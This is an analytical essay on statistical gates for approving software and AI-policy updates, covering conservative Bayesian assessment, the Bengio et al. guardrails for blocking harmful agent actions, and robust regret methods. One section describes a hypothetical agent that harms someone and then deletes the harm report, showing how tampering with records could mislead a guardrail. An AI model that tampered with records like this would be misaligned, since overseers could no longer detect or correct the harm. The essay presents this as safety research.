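The gates for self-modifying agents accept or reject a candidate almost entirely on its test results. Engineers who replace safety software in a nuclear plant have a lot of other evidence before testing starts, such as the old system's record over many years, how the developers built the new one and what they changed. A Bayesian gate can use this evidence once someone has turned it into a prior, but a badly chosen prior can make an unsafe replacement look safe.

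A reactor's protection system must shut the reactor down when a dangerous condition occurs, such as a very high temperature. Engineers call each such event a *demand*. The system's failure rate, θ, is the probability that it fails on a randomly chosen demand.

In the early 1990s, the safety case for Sizewell B, a British reactor, required the software in its main protection system to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recount that experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware backup could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted this, and extensive tests after licensing supported the weaker figure.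 But it was unclear how confident the regulators had to be, or how to account for the remaining doubt in the plant's risk calculations.

An expert who is fairly confident that a system fails at most once in 10,000 demands cannot safely treat 1 in 1,000 as certain, although some of the reasoning at the time assumed so. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands but can say nothing about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, the system fails every time if it falls in that 1%. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 1, or about 1 in 100. Almost all of this risk comes from the 1% doubt, so claiming a lower failure rate with the same doubt would hardly reduce it.

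### "No worse than the existing system"

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, study a new system that takes over the same job in the same plant. The old system is the baseline, with failure rate θ₀, and the new one is the candidate, with failure rate θ₁. The assessor doesn't know either rate but has some confidence, c, that the new system is no worse:

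P(θ₁ ≤ θ₀) = c

In the notation used earlier, the surplus is θ₀ − θ₁ and the margin is zero, so c is the prior probability that the update is acceptable. An assessor might base c on how often changes to similar software have made it worse. Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has estimated c numerically. For a bug fix, they suggest 0.5 as a cautious value, since programmers succeed more often than they make the software worse.

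An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every combination of θ₀ and θ₁, which hardly anyone could justify. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then considers every prior that fits those beliefs, updates each one on the test results, and reports the worst answer.

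Suppose the assessor can defend two statements:

- With 99% confidence, the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands.
- With 90% confidence, the new system is no worse than the old one.

Littlewood and colleagues compute the new system's expected failure rate, which is the probability that it fails on the next demand. In the worst case, the 1% doubt about the old system and the 10% doubt about the comparison never overlap, which leaves an 11% probability that the new system fails on every demand. In the other 89% of cases, both systems have a failure rate of 0.001, the highest the two statements permit. The expected failure rate before testing is therefore 0.11 × 1 + 0.89 × 0.001 ≈ 0.111.

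A system that always fails would fail its first test, so after some failure-free ("clean") tests, a different prior is the worst. It puts the 11% on a failure rate, z, that is low enough to pass the tests and high enough to do harm. After n clean tests, the worst-case expected failure rate is the largest value, over all z above 0.001, of

[0.11 × z × (1 − z)ⁿ + 0.89 × 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ] / [0.11 × (1 − z)ⁿ + 0.89 × 0.999ⁿ]

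For ten tests, the worst failure rate z is 9.6%, and a system with that rate passes all ten tests with probability 37%. The last two columns of the table add a belief that the old system may be perfect, meaning it never fails.

| Clean tests | Worst z | Worst-case expected failure rate | With 50% belief that the old system is perfect | With 95% belief that it is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.111 | 0.110 | 0.110 |
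| 10 | 9.6% | 0.0051 | 0.0047 | 0.0042 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.00104 | 0.00036 | 0.000061 |
| 10,000 | 0.11% | 0.001 | 0.000037 | 0.0000061 |

Ten clean tests reduce the estimate by a factor of more than 20, because they nearly rule out the very bad systems that accounted for most of it. The exact value of c soon matters little. With c = 0.5, the worst case falls from 0.51 before testing to about 0.0013 after 1,000 clean tests.

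### Why the estimate stops at 0.001

The estimate in the third column never falls below 0.001, however many tests the new system passes without a failure. Bayes' rule can only rescale the weights in a prior, so a failure rate with no weight before the tests has none afterwards. The worst prior gives no weight to any rate below 0.001. The assessor's two statements permit this prior because both have the form "at most", so the old system can be exactly as bad as the limit and the new one exactly as bad as the old one. The estimate stays at or above 0.001 even if the assessor is certain of both statements.

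To remove the floor, the assessor has to state some belief about how good the old system might be. Suppose the assessor is 50% confident that the old system is perfect, meaning it has no faults, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse. Then the probability that both are perfect is at least 40%. A perfect system always passes 10,000 tests, while a system that fails once in 1,000 demands has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing them all. Clean tests therefore shift the weight toward perfection, and the estimate falls toward zero. This requires the probability that the old system is perfect to be higher than the probability that the new one is worse, here 10%. Otherwise, the old system might be perfect only in cases where the new one is worse.

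Littlewood and colleagues say that how to estimate this probability is an open question. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, accept that a reactor protection system can be simple enough to be free of faults. They do not expect this of self-driving software, which relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. For such software, an assessor could lower the floor by describing the old system's failure rate in more detail. If the assessor's beliefs about that rate follow a Beta(1, 1000) distribution, with a mean of about 0.001, and c is 0.9, the floor drops to about 0.0001. The assessor then gives the old system only a 10% chance of having a failure rate below the floor.

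### The old system's record as a prior

Now suppose the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one (c = 1). Suppose also that the old system's record supports a full distribution for its failure rate, Beta(0.9, 900), again with a mean of about 0.001. Using this distribution as the prior for the new system seems cautious, because the new system cannot be worse.

With this prior, the expected failure rate after n tests without a failure is 0.9 / (900.9 + n). The table compares this rate with the worst case that Littlewood and colleagues calculate from the same beliefs.

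| Clean tests | Expected failure rate, shortcut | Expected failure rate, worst case | Worst case ÷ shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000999 | 0.000999 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.000473 | 0.000500 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.000083 | 0.000138 | 1.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.0000089 | 0.0000263 | 2.9 |

The shortcut is too optimistic as soon as testing begins, and becomes more so as clean tests accumulate, because it implicitly assumes that the old and new systems have equal failure rates. The rates must be equal if the new system is never worse than the old one and yet has the same distribution of failure rates. Equality is the most pessimistic possibility before any tests, but once there are clean tests, a partial improvement gives a more pessimistic result.

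For example, suppose the old system fails once in 500 demands. If the new one fails equally often, it has about a 1 in 500 million chance of passing 10,000 tests, so clean results practically rule this out. But if the developers fixed the most frequent faults and the new system fails once in 4,200 demands, about eight times less often, it has a 9% chance of passing all the tests, so clean results don't rule this out. The worst prior for 10,000 tests assumes this kind of improvement. Every old failure rate above 1 in 4,200, about three quarters of the distribution, improves to exactly that level, and lower rates stay the same.

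The prior in the shortcut is therefore misspecified, even if everything the assessor said about the two systems is true, because it adds the undefended belief that they are equal. Littlewood and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when software stays the same and its environment changes. For example, engineers reused a guidance unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

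### Each claim has its own worst prior

A gate with a posterior guarantee uses the probability that the failure rate is within a limit, while the calculations so far give an expected failure rate. Each needs its own worst prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that no prior is the worst for every claim, and that using the worst prior for one claim to assess another always gives an optimistic result.

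With the two beliefs from the first example, the prior that gives the highest expected failure rate after 1,000 clean tests puts its 11% of doubt at z = 0.2%. Under this prior, the probability that the new system's failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000 demands is 96%, so a gate that requires 95% accepts the update. But the worst prior for this claim puts the 11% just above the limit, where tests can't distinguish it from a rate exactly at the limit. The correct worst-case probability is therefore 89%, however many clean tests the system passes, and the gate should reject the update.

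*Robust Bayesian inference* also uses a set of priors, but it does so to measure how much the choice of prior matters. The analyst computes the highest and lowest posterior probabilities over the set, and a narrow range means the choice matters little. In the earlier example with 4 failures in 200 tests, the probability that the candidate meets the limit ranges from 0.88 under the sceptical prior to 0.995 under the optimistic one. With a threshold of 0.95, whether the update passes therefore depends on the prior. A conservative gate uses only the lowest probability in the range.

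Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measure how much a convenient prior can reduce the testing needed to support a reliability claim. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands are enough to conclude that a system will handle the next 46 demands without failure with 99% probability. They then keep only the uniform prior's weight on each of three ranges of failure rates, and take the worst prior that agrees with those weights. For this claim and two similar ones, the required number of clean demands rises to between about 39,000 and 52,000. Most of the apparent strength of the original evidence came from the shape of the prior within each range, which people usually choose for mathematical convenience.

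After a failure, engineers often fix the fault and start counting again from zero. It is more cautious to assume that the fix changed nothing and keep the failure on the record. The uniform prior then requires 9,229 demands in total instead of 4,602. If the assessor has stated beliefs about only two ranges, a single failure reduces the worst-case probability of future success to zero, and further testing cannot raise it.

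### When a good record counts against the replacement

Manufacturers often argue that a product is "proven in use" because it or a similar product has worked well elsewhere. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, extend the method to such arguments. The update may change the system, its environment or both, and the assessor uses evidence of failure-free operation in both the old and new situations.

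Several kinds of evidence can support the belief that a new system is better than the old one, some more strongly than others. If engineers add an independent safety monitor to an existing system, the new version can fail only on demands where the old one also failed, unless the monitor itself causes a failure. If a new system comes from a better development process, it is probably more reliable, but it could be an unusually bad product. Results from deliberately harsh tests suggest that a system will do at least as well in normal use.

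In one of their examples, a company has tested a self-driving car in City A and wants to use it in City B. It is 90% confident, for each city, that the car causes at most one fatal accident in 10 billion miles, and 95% confident that City B is no more dangerous than City A. It wants to be 95% confident that the car in City B is at least as safe as an average human driver, with at most one fatal accident in 100 million miles. Salako and colleagues' formula gives the number of fatality-free miles that it needs in City B:

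| Fatality-free miles in City A | Fatality-free miles needed in City B |
|---|---|
| None | 81 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |
| 100 billion | 1.02 billion |

A company that ignored City A would need 75.5 million miles. A moderate record in City A therefore saves a lot of testing, but beyond a certain point a better record makes City B harder to approve.

The company's stated beliefs leave a 5% chance that City B is more dangerous. In the worst prior, that 5% consists of cases where the car is almost perfectly safe in City A and just over the limit in City B. A car that averages one fatal accident per 10 billion miles would be very unlikely to drive 100 billion miles without one, while an almost perfect car would probably manage it. So the long clean record in City A makes it more likely that the car is almost perfect there, which in this prior means it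 is unsafe in City B.

Salako and colleagues also try a stronger belief, that the 95% confidence holds in each case, whether the car is very safe, moderately safe or unsafe in City A. This delays the effect but doesn't remove it.

### The objection that nobody holds the worst prior

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to priors that no sensible engineer would hold, such as the belief that a car that is nearly perfect in one city must be slightly too dangerous in the next. They offer three replies. First, the assessor may have left out a belief that the evidence supports, and adding it would exclude the absurd prior, just as a belief in perfection removes the floor at 0.001. Second, the prior may be an extreme version of other, plausible priors, in which case excluding it alone would change almost nothing. Third, the absurd result may reveal a mistake in how the assessor translated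 the evidence into beliefs.

Salako and Muhammad add that the assessor's real beliefs are the stated ones, and that the worst prior is only a cautious interpretation of them. As the assessor describes the prior in more detail, the worst-case result approaches the ordinary Bayesian one. The difference between the two results measures how much of a conclusion depends on details of the prior that nobody has justified.

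These replies are convincing if the question is whether the stated evidence is enough to approve an update. They don't show that the worst-case figure is a good forecast. A worst-case failure rate of 0.00104 is the highest expected rate that fits the evidence, and the assessor's own estimate may be much lower. If a gate based on this figure requires 40,000 clean tests when 5,000 would have been enough, a worse system may also stay in use during the extra testing, and the calculation doesn't include the harm this causes.

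The first reply can also be abused, because an assessor who dislikes the result can keep adding beliefs until the update passes. Salako and colleagues call it unethical and dangerous to choose the form of belief that gives the most favorable answer. A developer could guard against this by recording the beliefs, and the evidence for each, before testing. An outside auditor could then repeat the calculation and challenge each belief.

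### Doubts about the tests themselves

A cautious prior for the failure rate doesn't help if the model of the tests is wrong. The calculations above assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider assessors who mostly believe this but allow a 5% chance that successes tend to come in runs, for instance because the test cases are too easy. As failure-free tests accumulate, the worst-case confidence that the system's failure rate is within its limit rises to a peak and then falls toward zero.

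In the extreme case, one success guarantees that all later tests succeed. A system with a failure probability just over the limit of 1 in 10,000 then has about a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests. But if the tests are independent, any system with some faults eventually fails one. A long enough run of passes therefore starts to look like evidence that the tests are uninformative.

Believing that the system may be perfect helps here too, because a perfect system would also pass every test. Salako and Zhao show in their other 2022 paper that the worst-case confidence then levels off instead of collapsing. With a 70% belief that the system is perfect and a 5% chance that the tests are dependent in this way, the confidence levels off at 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.05), or about 93%. A gate that requires 95% would never accept the system on passed tests alone. The developer would have to show that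 the tests can detect failures, for example by running them on software with known faults.

### Checking stated confidence against experience

The simulation check described earlier can't reveal a wrong prior, so assessors also need to compare their stated confidence with real outcomes. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) argue that companies and regulators should study how often past safety claims were wrong, and by how much. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where such claims were badly wrong.

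They show why this matters with a short formula. Suppose an assessor is confident to degree p that a system's failure rate is at most q, and certain that it is at most Q. The probability that the next demand fails is then at most

p × q + (1 − p) × Q

With p = 99%, q = one in a billion and Q = 1 in 1,000, the result is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. Strigini (2025) makes the same point with frequencies. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but 10% have one in 100 flights, then a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 per flight.

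Few nuclear plants replace their protection systems, so assessors have a short track record. Suppose they make 20 claims, each with 99% confidence. If 99% of such claims are true, all 20 will hold with probability 82%, but if only 95% are true, all 20 will still hold with probability 36%. A perfect record of this length is therefore weak evidence that the assessors are well calibrated. Developers who update AI systems every month could build a longer record if they wrote down their confidence each time and later measured how the update performed.

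A developer can also limit the harm from a wrong claim while evidence accumulates. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes limiting a new system's use at first and extending it as safe operation builds confidence. The early period can be long. If an assessor is 80% confident that a system has at most one accident in 100,000 missions, the system needs about 1,000 accident-free missions before the worst-case risk of an accident on the next mission falls to 1 in 10,000.

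Each update interrupts this process, because the clean missions were run by the previous version. Some of that record carries over if the developer believes the new version is no worse, but the doubt accumulates with each update. If a developer is 90% confident that each of five successive updates made the system no worse, their confidence that the last version is no worse than the original can be as low as 50%.

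## Checking an action against every credible theory

The conservative method for nuclear software covers every prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) instead start from a single prior and consider every theory of the world that is still credible once the data are taken into account. A *theory* here assigns a probability to every possible series of observations and to harm from any action in any situation.

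Bengio and colleagues propose a *guardrail*, a check that runs while an AI system is in use. It blocks a proposed action if the probability of harm exceeds a limit under any sufficiently credible theory. The guardrail checks individual actions and does not decide whether an update can be deployed. A developer could replace the system's policy every day, and the guardrail would only check the actions each new policy proposed. They chose this design because nobody can test a system in every possible situation, but it may be feasible to assess the current one.

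Suppose three theories remain and the limit is a 5% probability of harm.

| Theory | Posterior weight | Predicted probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 9% | 20% | 1.8% |
| C | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

The posterior-weighted average prediction is 3.6%, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, even though the real risk is 20% if B is true. A guardrail that always used the highest prediction would never underestimate the risk if the true theory is on the list, but one far-fetched theory could then block every action. The guardrail therefore needs a way to decide which theories it can safely ignore.

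### Independent data

The simpler of the two main results assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. It also assumes that the theories can be listed, that no two are identical, and that the true one has some prior weight. A theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the true theory's posterior weight approaches 1 as data accumulate. After some number of observations, the true theory always has more weight than any other.

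From then on, the guardrail can use one cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. In the table this is B, so the guardrail blocks the action. The cautious theory's predicted harm is at least as large as the true theory's, because its product is at least as large and its weight is no larger.

The theorem does not specify how many observations this takes, so a developer cannot tell when the protection begins. The wait can be long if two theories make similar predictions. Suppose the true theory starts with a thousandth of a rival's weight, and the two theories assign probabilities of 50% and 51% to the same outcome. On average, the true theory needs about 35,000 observations for its weight to equal the rival's.

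### Data that shift over time

Real observations are rarely independent, because users react to a system and its actions affect what it observes next. The other result still holds when observations depend on earlier ones or their distribution changes, as long as the true theory describes how. The true theory may then never have the largest posterior weight, but with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight.

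For example, suppose a coin is fair, and the only rival theory gives heads a probability of 90%. Each theory starts with half the weight. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's weight, so W starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the true theory's weight falls to 36% and W rises to 2.8. If it lands tails, the weight rises to 83% and W falls to 1.2. Both results are equally likely, so the average of W stays at 2. W behaves like the imaginary wealth in the betting tests for self-modifying agents, so Ville's inequality applies again, and the probability that W ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1/20.

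The guardrail ranks theories from heaviest to lightest and counts a theory as credible if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all heavier theories. This cutoff α is not an error rate, and the credible theories together usually hold far more than α of the total weight. In the table, B holds 9.1% of the combined weight of A and B, and C holds 1% of the total.

| α | Theories kept | Highest predicted harm | Decision |
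|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 1% | Allow |
| 5% | A, B | 20% | Block |
| 0.5% | A, B, C | 90% | Block |

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While it does, the highest risk predicted by any theory in the set is at least the true risk.

This guarantee combines all three meanings of "safe". The posterior determines an uncertainty set, the guardrail takes the worst case over that set, and 1 − δ is a frequentist probability. A single δ covers every check the guardrail ever makes, because all of them are valid as long as the true theory is in the set. The developer therefore does not have to divide δ among the checks the way a gate divides its error budget among updates.

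The condition on α is hard to apply because nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, so the developer has to guess a lower limit for it. With δ = 0.05 and a prior weight of one in a million, α must be below 5 in 100 million. The guardrail must then keep every theory that holds more than about that share of the total weight, so at first it can drop almost none. Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that needs no set, but it divides the largest product of weight and harm by δ times the true theory's prior weight. With these numbers, the 1.8% in the first table becomes 360,000, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

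Data can quickly shrink the set of credible theories when the theories disagree about what the system will observe. If a false theory starts with 10% of the weight, and every observation is twice as likely under the true theory, 41 observations are enough to remove the false one from the set. But if two theories predict the same observations and disagree only about harm, no amount of data can distinguish them.

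### Harm and recorded harm

Bengio and colleagues give an example of two such theories. In one, the harm variable equals 1 when harm has occurred, and in the other it equals 1 when there is a record of harm. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If the recorded-harm theory starts with ten times the weight of the other, it still has ten times the weight after a million observations.

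If the recording ever fails, the data favor the wrong theory. Suppose an agent injures someone and then deletes the report. The log shows no harm, as the recorded-harm theory predicted, so the theory about real harm loses weight, perhaps a lot. The guardrail could then drop the theory that developers care about and limit only the probability that harm is recorded.

A very small α offers some protection because both theories then probably remain in the set until the first failure. If the theory about real harm also counts tampering with the records as harmful, the guardrail may block the first attempt. This works only if that theory predicts the tampering before it happens, because the tampering corrupts the evidence.

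### An experiment with exploding rewards

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options. Each option has a known list of ten random zeros and ones, and the game has one hidden list of the same kind. An option's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a 1, and individual rewards vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The game explodes and ends if a reward exceeds a threshold, which is set at the average reward that the best option typically offers, so pursuing high rewards also raises the risk of an explosion.

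The prior gives equal weight to each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists. Each of the 10,000 games lasted at most 25 steps. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and many games exploded. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. At intermediate values, it performed slightly better or slightly worse than a guardrail that used the posterior average. The guardrail designed for independent data was also extremely cautious, although the data here were not independent.

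The theorem guarantees that the guardrail's estimate is at least as high as the true risk with probability 1 − 1,024α. This probability is about 90% for α = 0.0001, but the theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds about 0.001. In a separate run, the estimates at larger values of α were high enough much more often than the theorem requires. But this good overall record came from less dangerous actions. When the true probability of an explosion was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

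### From one action to a whole policy

Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 10% per action. If every action carries a 10% risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 actions is 93%. To keep the risk of an explosion over a whole game at 5%, the limit per action would have to be about 0.2%.

An update gate has to assess this total before deployment. The theorem for shifting data still applies in principle if the "action" is deploying the candidate π₁ for a year and "harm" is any serious harm during that year. But each theory must then predict which situations will arise, what π₁ will do in them and how people will respond, whereas a guardrail is given the current situation and the proposed action.

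Judging a whole policy can also be less pessimistic than adding up the worst-case risks of its actions. Suppose a policy takes two actions. Under one theory, the first has a 4% risk and the second has none, and under another theory the risks are swapped. Each action has a worst-case risk of 4%, which adds up to 8%, but the policy's total risk is 4% under either theory.

Rejecting an update leaves the baseline in use, but a guardrail that blocks an action needs a safe alternative, which a self-driving car halfway through a turn may not have.

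*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already applied a similar idea to whole policies. Its agent adds theories to a set, starting with those that have the most posterior weight, until the set holds more than a share β, such as 95%, of the total. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case expected reward over that set, though it sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose the action. If the true theory and the mentor's true policy both have some prior weight, the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help. With a suitable list of theories and a high enough β, it is also very unlikely to be the first to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody thought to forbid it. The agent is a mathematical ideal, because the calculation is far too large to carry out in general.

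A later proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), sets separate risk limits for single outputs and for a whole deployment. Its system answers questions by approximating a posterior, and a guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much. Many acceptable answers could still add up to an unacceptable risk, so the developer must check the deployment limit separately or assume that it holds. One option is to divide the total allowed risk among the answers.

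Bengio and colleagues also bound the probability that training produces a predictor that would exceed the deployment limit. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar errors, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. Nobody can compute either number directly. They argue that the share is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For a mental-health chatbot, they imagine 100 critical moments with each of 100 users. If each error had an independent probability of 1%, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In practice, one blind spot, such as a failure to recognize a certain kind of manipulation, could cause all of those errors at once.

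### A lower bound during training

A developer can also use a posterior earlier, to make a cautious candidate. *Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)* (Chatterjee, 2026) trains a policy from a fixed log of past actions and results. For each action in each situation, the method estimates the long-run reward and subtracts a multiple of the posterior standard deviation. Actions with little data have a large standard deviation, so the training tends to avoid them. A second penalty grows as the new policy departs from the logged behavior. A gate would still have to decide whether to accept the resulting candidate.

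For problems with a finite number of situations and actions, Chatterjee states that the estimated return is a valid lower bound for every policy, with probability at least 1 − δ over the data. The proof has a gap, because one step works only if the safety margin for uncertain transitions is small enough. Meeting that condition in Chatterjee's grid-maze experiment, with δ = 0.05, would take about 18,000 observations of each of the 144 combinations of situation and action, but the log had only about 15,000 observations in total.

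Another theorem limits how much an update can reduce the lower bound, depending on how far the policy moves. This limit can be too large to be useful. Suppose values stay between -1 and 1, and the new policy has a KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) of only 0.01 from both the logged behavior and the previous policy. With the maze's discount factor of 0.97, the limit is still about 9.4, when reaching the goal is worth 1.

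The experiments had mixed results. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, and the score is the number of steps before the pole falls.

| Method | Grid maze, average return | CartPole, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the logged behavior | 0.318 | 499.67 |
| Learn values without caution | −0.199 | 284.13 |
| BCPO | 0.628 | 200.53 |

In CartPole, Chatterjee had only 3,030 logged steps and used disagreement among five neural networks in place of the posterior's uncertainty. BCPO came close to a perfect score early in training, then deteriorated as the networks disagreed more. A gate that compared the final policy with the imitation policy would have rejected the final one. The pessimistic estimate did not prevent the decline, so a separate test is still needed.

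### When the prior excludes the truth

If the true theory has a prior weight of zero, the guardrail's guarantee fails, because the cutoff α would have to be below zero, which is impossible. With independent data, the posterior still moves toward the theories that best predict the observations, but those theories can be wrong about harm.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fair coin and a prior that allows only two theories, both of which say the coin is biased. Suppose one theory puts the probability of heads at 70%, the other puts it at 30%, and tails means harm. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 in favor of the 70% theory. With α = 0.001, the guardrail keeps only that theory and estimates the probability of harm at 30%, when it is 50%. More data do not fix this error, because the posterior keeps swinging between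 near-certainty in one false theory and near-certainty in the other.

Bayes' rule compares theories only with one another, so the posterior alone can't show that all of them are wrong. An auditor could detect this by checking the theories' predictions against the data. For example, if two theories both treat a coin as clearly biased, about 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses would be practically impossible under either. The check fails if the theories predict everyday events well and are wrong only about situations that have not yet occurred.

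*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an essay on a web forum, argues that the guarantee is circular, because verifying that the list contains an adequate theory of the world is the same safety problem that the guarantee was supposed to solve. This goes a little too far, since a developer can believe that the truth is somewhere on a long list without knowing which theory it is. Bengio and colleagues defend the assumption that the list contains the truth this way in their 2026 paper, which allows theories written in ordinary language, mathematics or computer code of any length.

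However, a longer list gives each theory less prior weight. Suppose the prior halves a theory's weight for every extra bit in its description. A true theory of 100 bits, about 12 characters of text, would then have a weight of about 10⁻³⁰. With δ = 0.05, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³², and an α that small might make the guardrail block nearly everything. The 2026 bound avoids this condition by measuring harm with the posterior itself, but if the posterior gives little or no weight to a real hazard, a predictor can satisfy the bound and still be dangerous.

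BCPO can fail even if its prior gives every possible transition some weight. Its safety margin shrinks as data accumulate, and the formula counts the prior as extra data. After ten observations of an action in the grid maze, the margin is about 1.3 if the prior counts for almost nothing, but 0.04 if it counts as 10,000 observations. If the stronger prior implies that the action almost never leads to the trap, when it really does so 20% of the time, the ten real observations barely change the estimate. The error is then about ten times the margin, and Chatterjee's lower bound can be too high.

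The penalty for departing from the logged behavior does not depend on this prior. If the KL divergence between the new and logged behavior is 0.02 in some situation, the probability of any action differs between the two by at most ten percentage points. The penalty therefore gives some protection against a wrong prior if the logged behavior was safe, but small differences can add up over many steps.

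## Worst-case comparison over plausible environments

A worst-case gate needs only an uncertainty set, not the prior that the guardrail in the previous section uses to rank its theories. The updates it accepts depend on how the developer builds the set and how the gate compares the candidate with the baseline.

### Environments that fit the data

Researchers usually model the environment as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a list of states, a list of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and *transition probabilities*, which give the chance of each next state and depend only on the current state and action. A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

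Suppose the developer knows the rewards but has to estimate the transition probabilities from a log. If a website offered a discount 100 times to visitors in some state, and 60 then bought something, 30 kept browsing and 10 left, the estimates are 60%, 30% and 10%. The uncertainty set contains every MDP whose probabilities are close enough to the estimates. The usual measure of closeness adds up the absolute differences. If the limit is 0.2, the set allows probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, but not 45%, 40% and 15%, whose differences add up to 0.3.

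Petrik and colleagues choose the limit, e, so that the set contains the true environment with probability at least 1 − δ. With S states, A actions and N samples of a particular action in a particular state, it is

e = √[(2 / N) × ln(S × A × 2^S / δ)]

The factor S × A appears because the estimates for all state-action pairs must be accurate at once. The factor 2^S covers every group of next states whose total probability the estimate could get wrong. With 36 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, it takes about 6,600 samples of a pair to reduce e to 0.1. With 16 samples or fewer, e is above 2, the largest distance possible, so the set rules out nothing for that pair.

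### Comparing both policies in the same environment

Suppose only two environments are possible, and the policies would earn the following in each.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 5 | 9 |
| Baseline | 4 | 8 |
| Difference | +1 | +1 |

The candidate is better by 1 in both environments, so the worst difference is +1 and the gate accepts it. A more common test compares the candidate's worst result, 5, with the baseline's best, 8, and rejects it. But those results come from different environments, only one of which can be real. The common test would also reject an identical copy of the baseline, because the baseline's worst result, 4, is below its best, 8.

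Petrik and colleagues therefore look for the policy π₁ that maximizes

min over M in U of [J(π₁, M) − J(π₀, M)]

They call this minimizing *robust baseline regret*, where regret is how far the new policy falls short of the baseline. The baseline scores exactly zero, so the best policy never scores below zero, and at worst the method keeps the baseline.

The common test is also safe, but it can reject an obvious improvement, however large its advantage in practice. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the candidate gains 1 by correcting a mistake in a state that the developer understands well. Both policies then pass through a poorly understood state worth anything from −10 to +10. The candidate's worst return is −9 and the baseline's best is +10, so the common test rejects the candidate, even though it returns 1 more than the baseline whatever the poorly understood state is worth.

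The best policy may have to act at random. Suppose the baseline earns 2 in the first of two environments and 1 in the second. One candidate earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each candidate merely matches the baseline in one environment, so neither has a guaranteed gain. A policy that flips a coin to choose between them earns 2.5 and 1.5 on average, a gain of 0.5 in both environments.

### A hard calculation

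With two environments, anyone can check the worst difference by hand. But the sets built from data contain infinitely many environments, and Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the worst difference over such sets is NP-hard, even for a single given candidate, so no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large problem.

The worst return of one policy is much easier to find than the worst difference in return between the candidate and the baseline. For one policy, an algorithm can work backwards through the states and choose the worst transition probabilities for each. The worst difference requires one environment that is bad for the candidate and good for the baseline. Transition probabilities that hurt the candidate in one state may also hurt the baseline, so the algorithm can't choose them separately for each state.

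The problem becomes easy if the developer knows exactly what happens after each of the baseline's actions. The baseline's return is then a fixed number, and the developer only has to find the candidate's worst return. Petrik and colleagues assume this knowledge in their practical algorithm, reasoning that the log usually comes from the baseline and so contains many samples of its actions.

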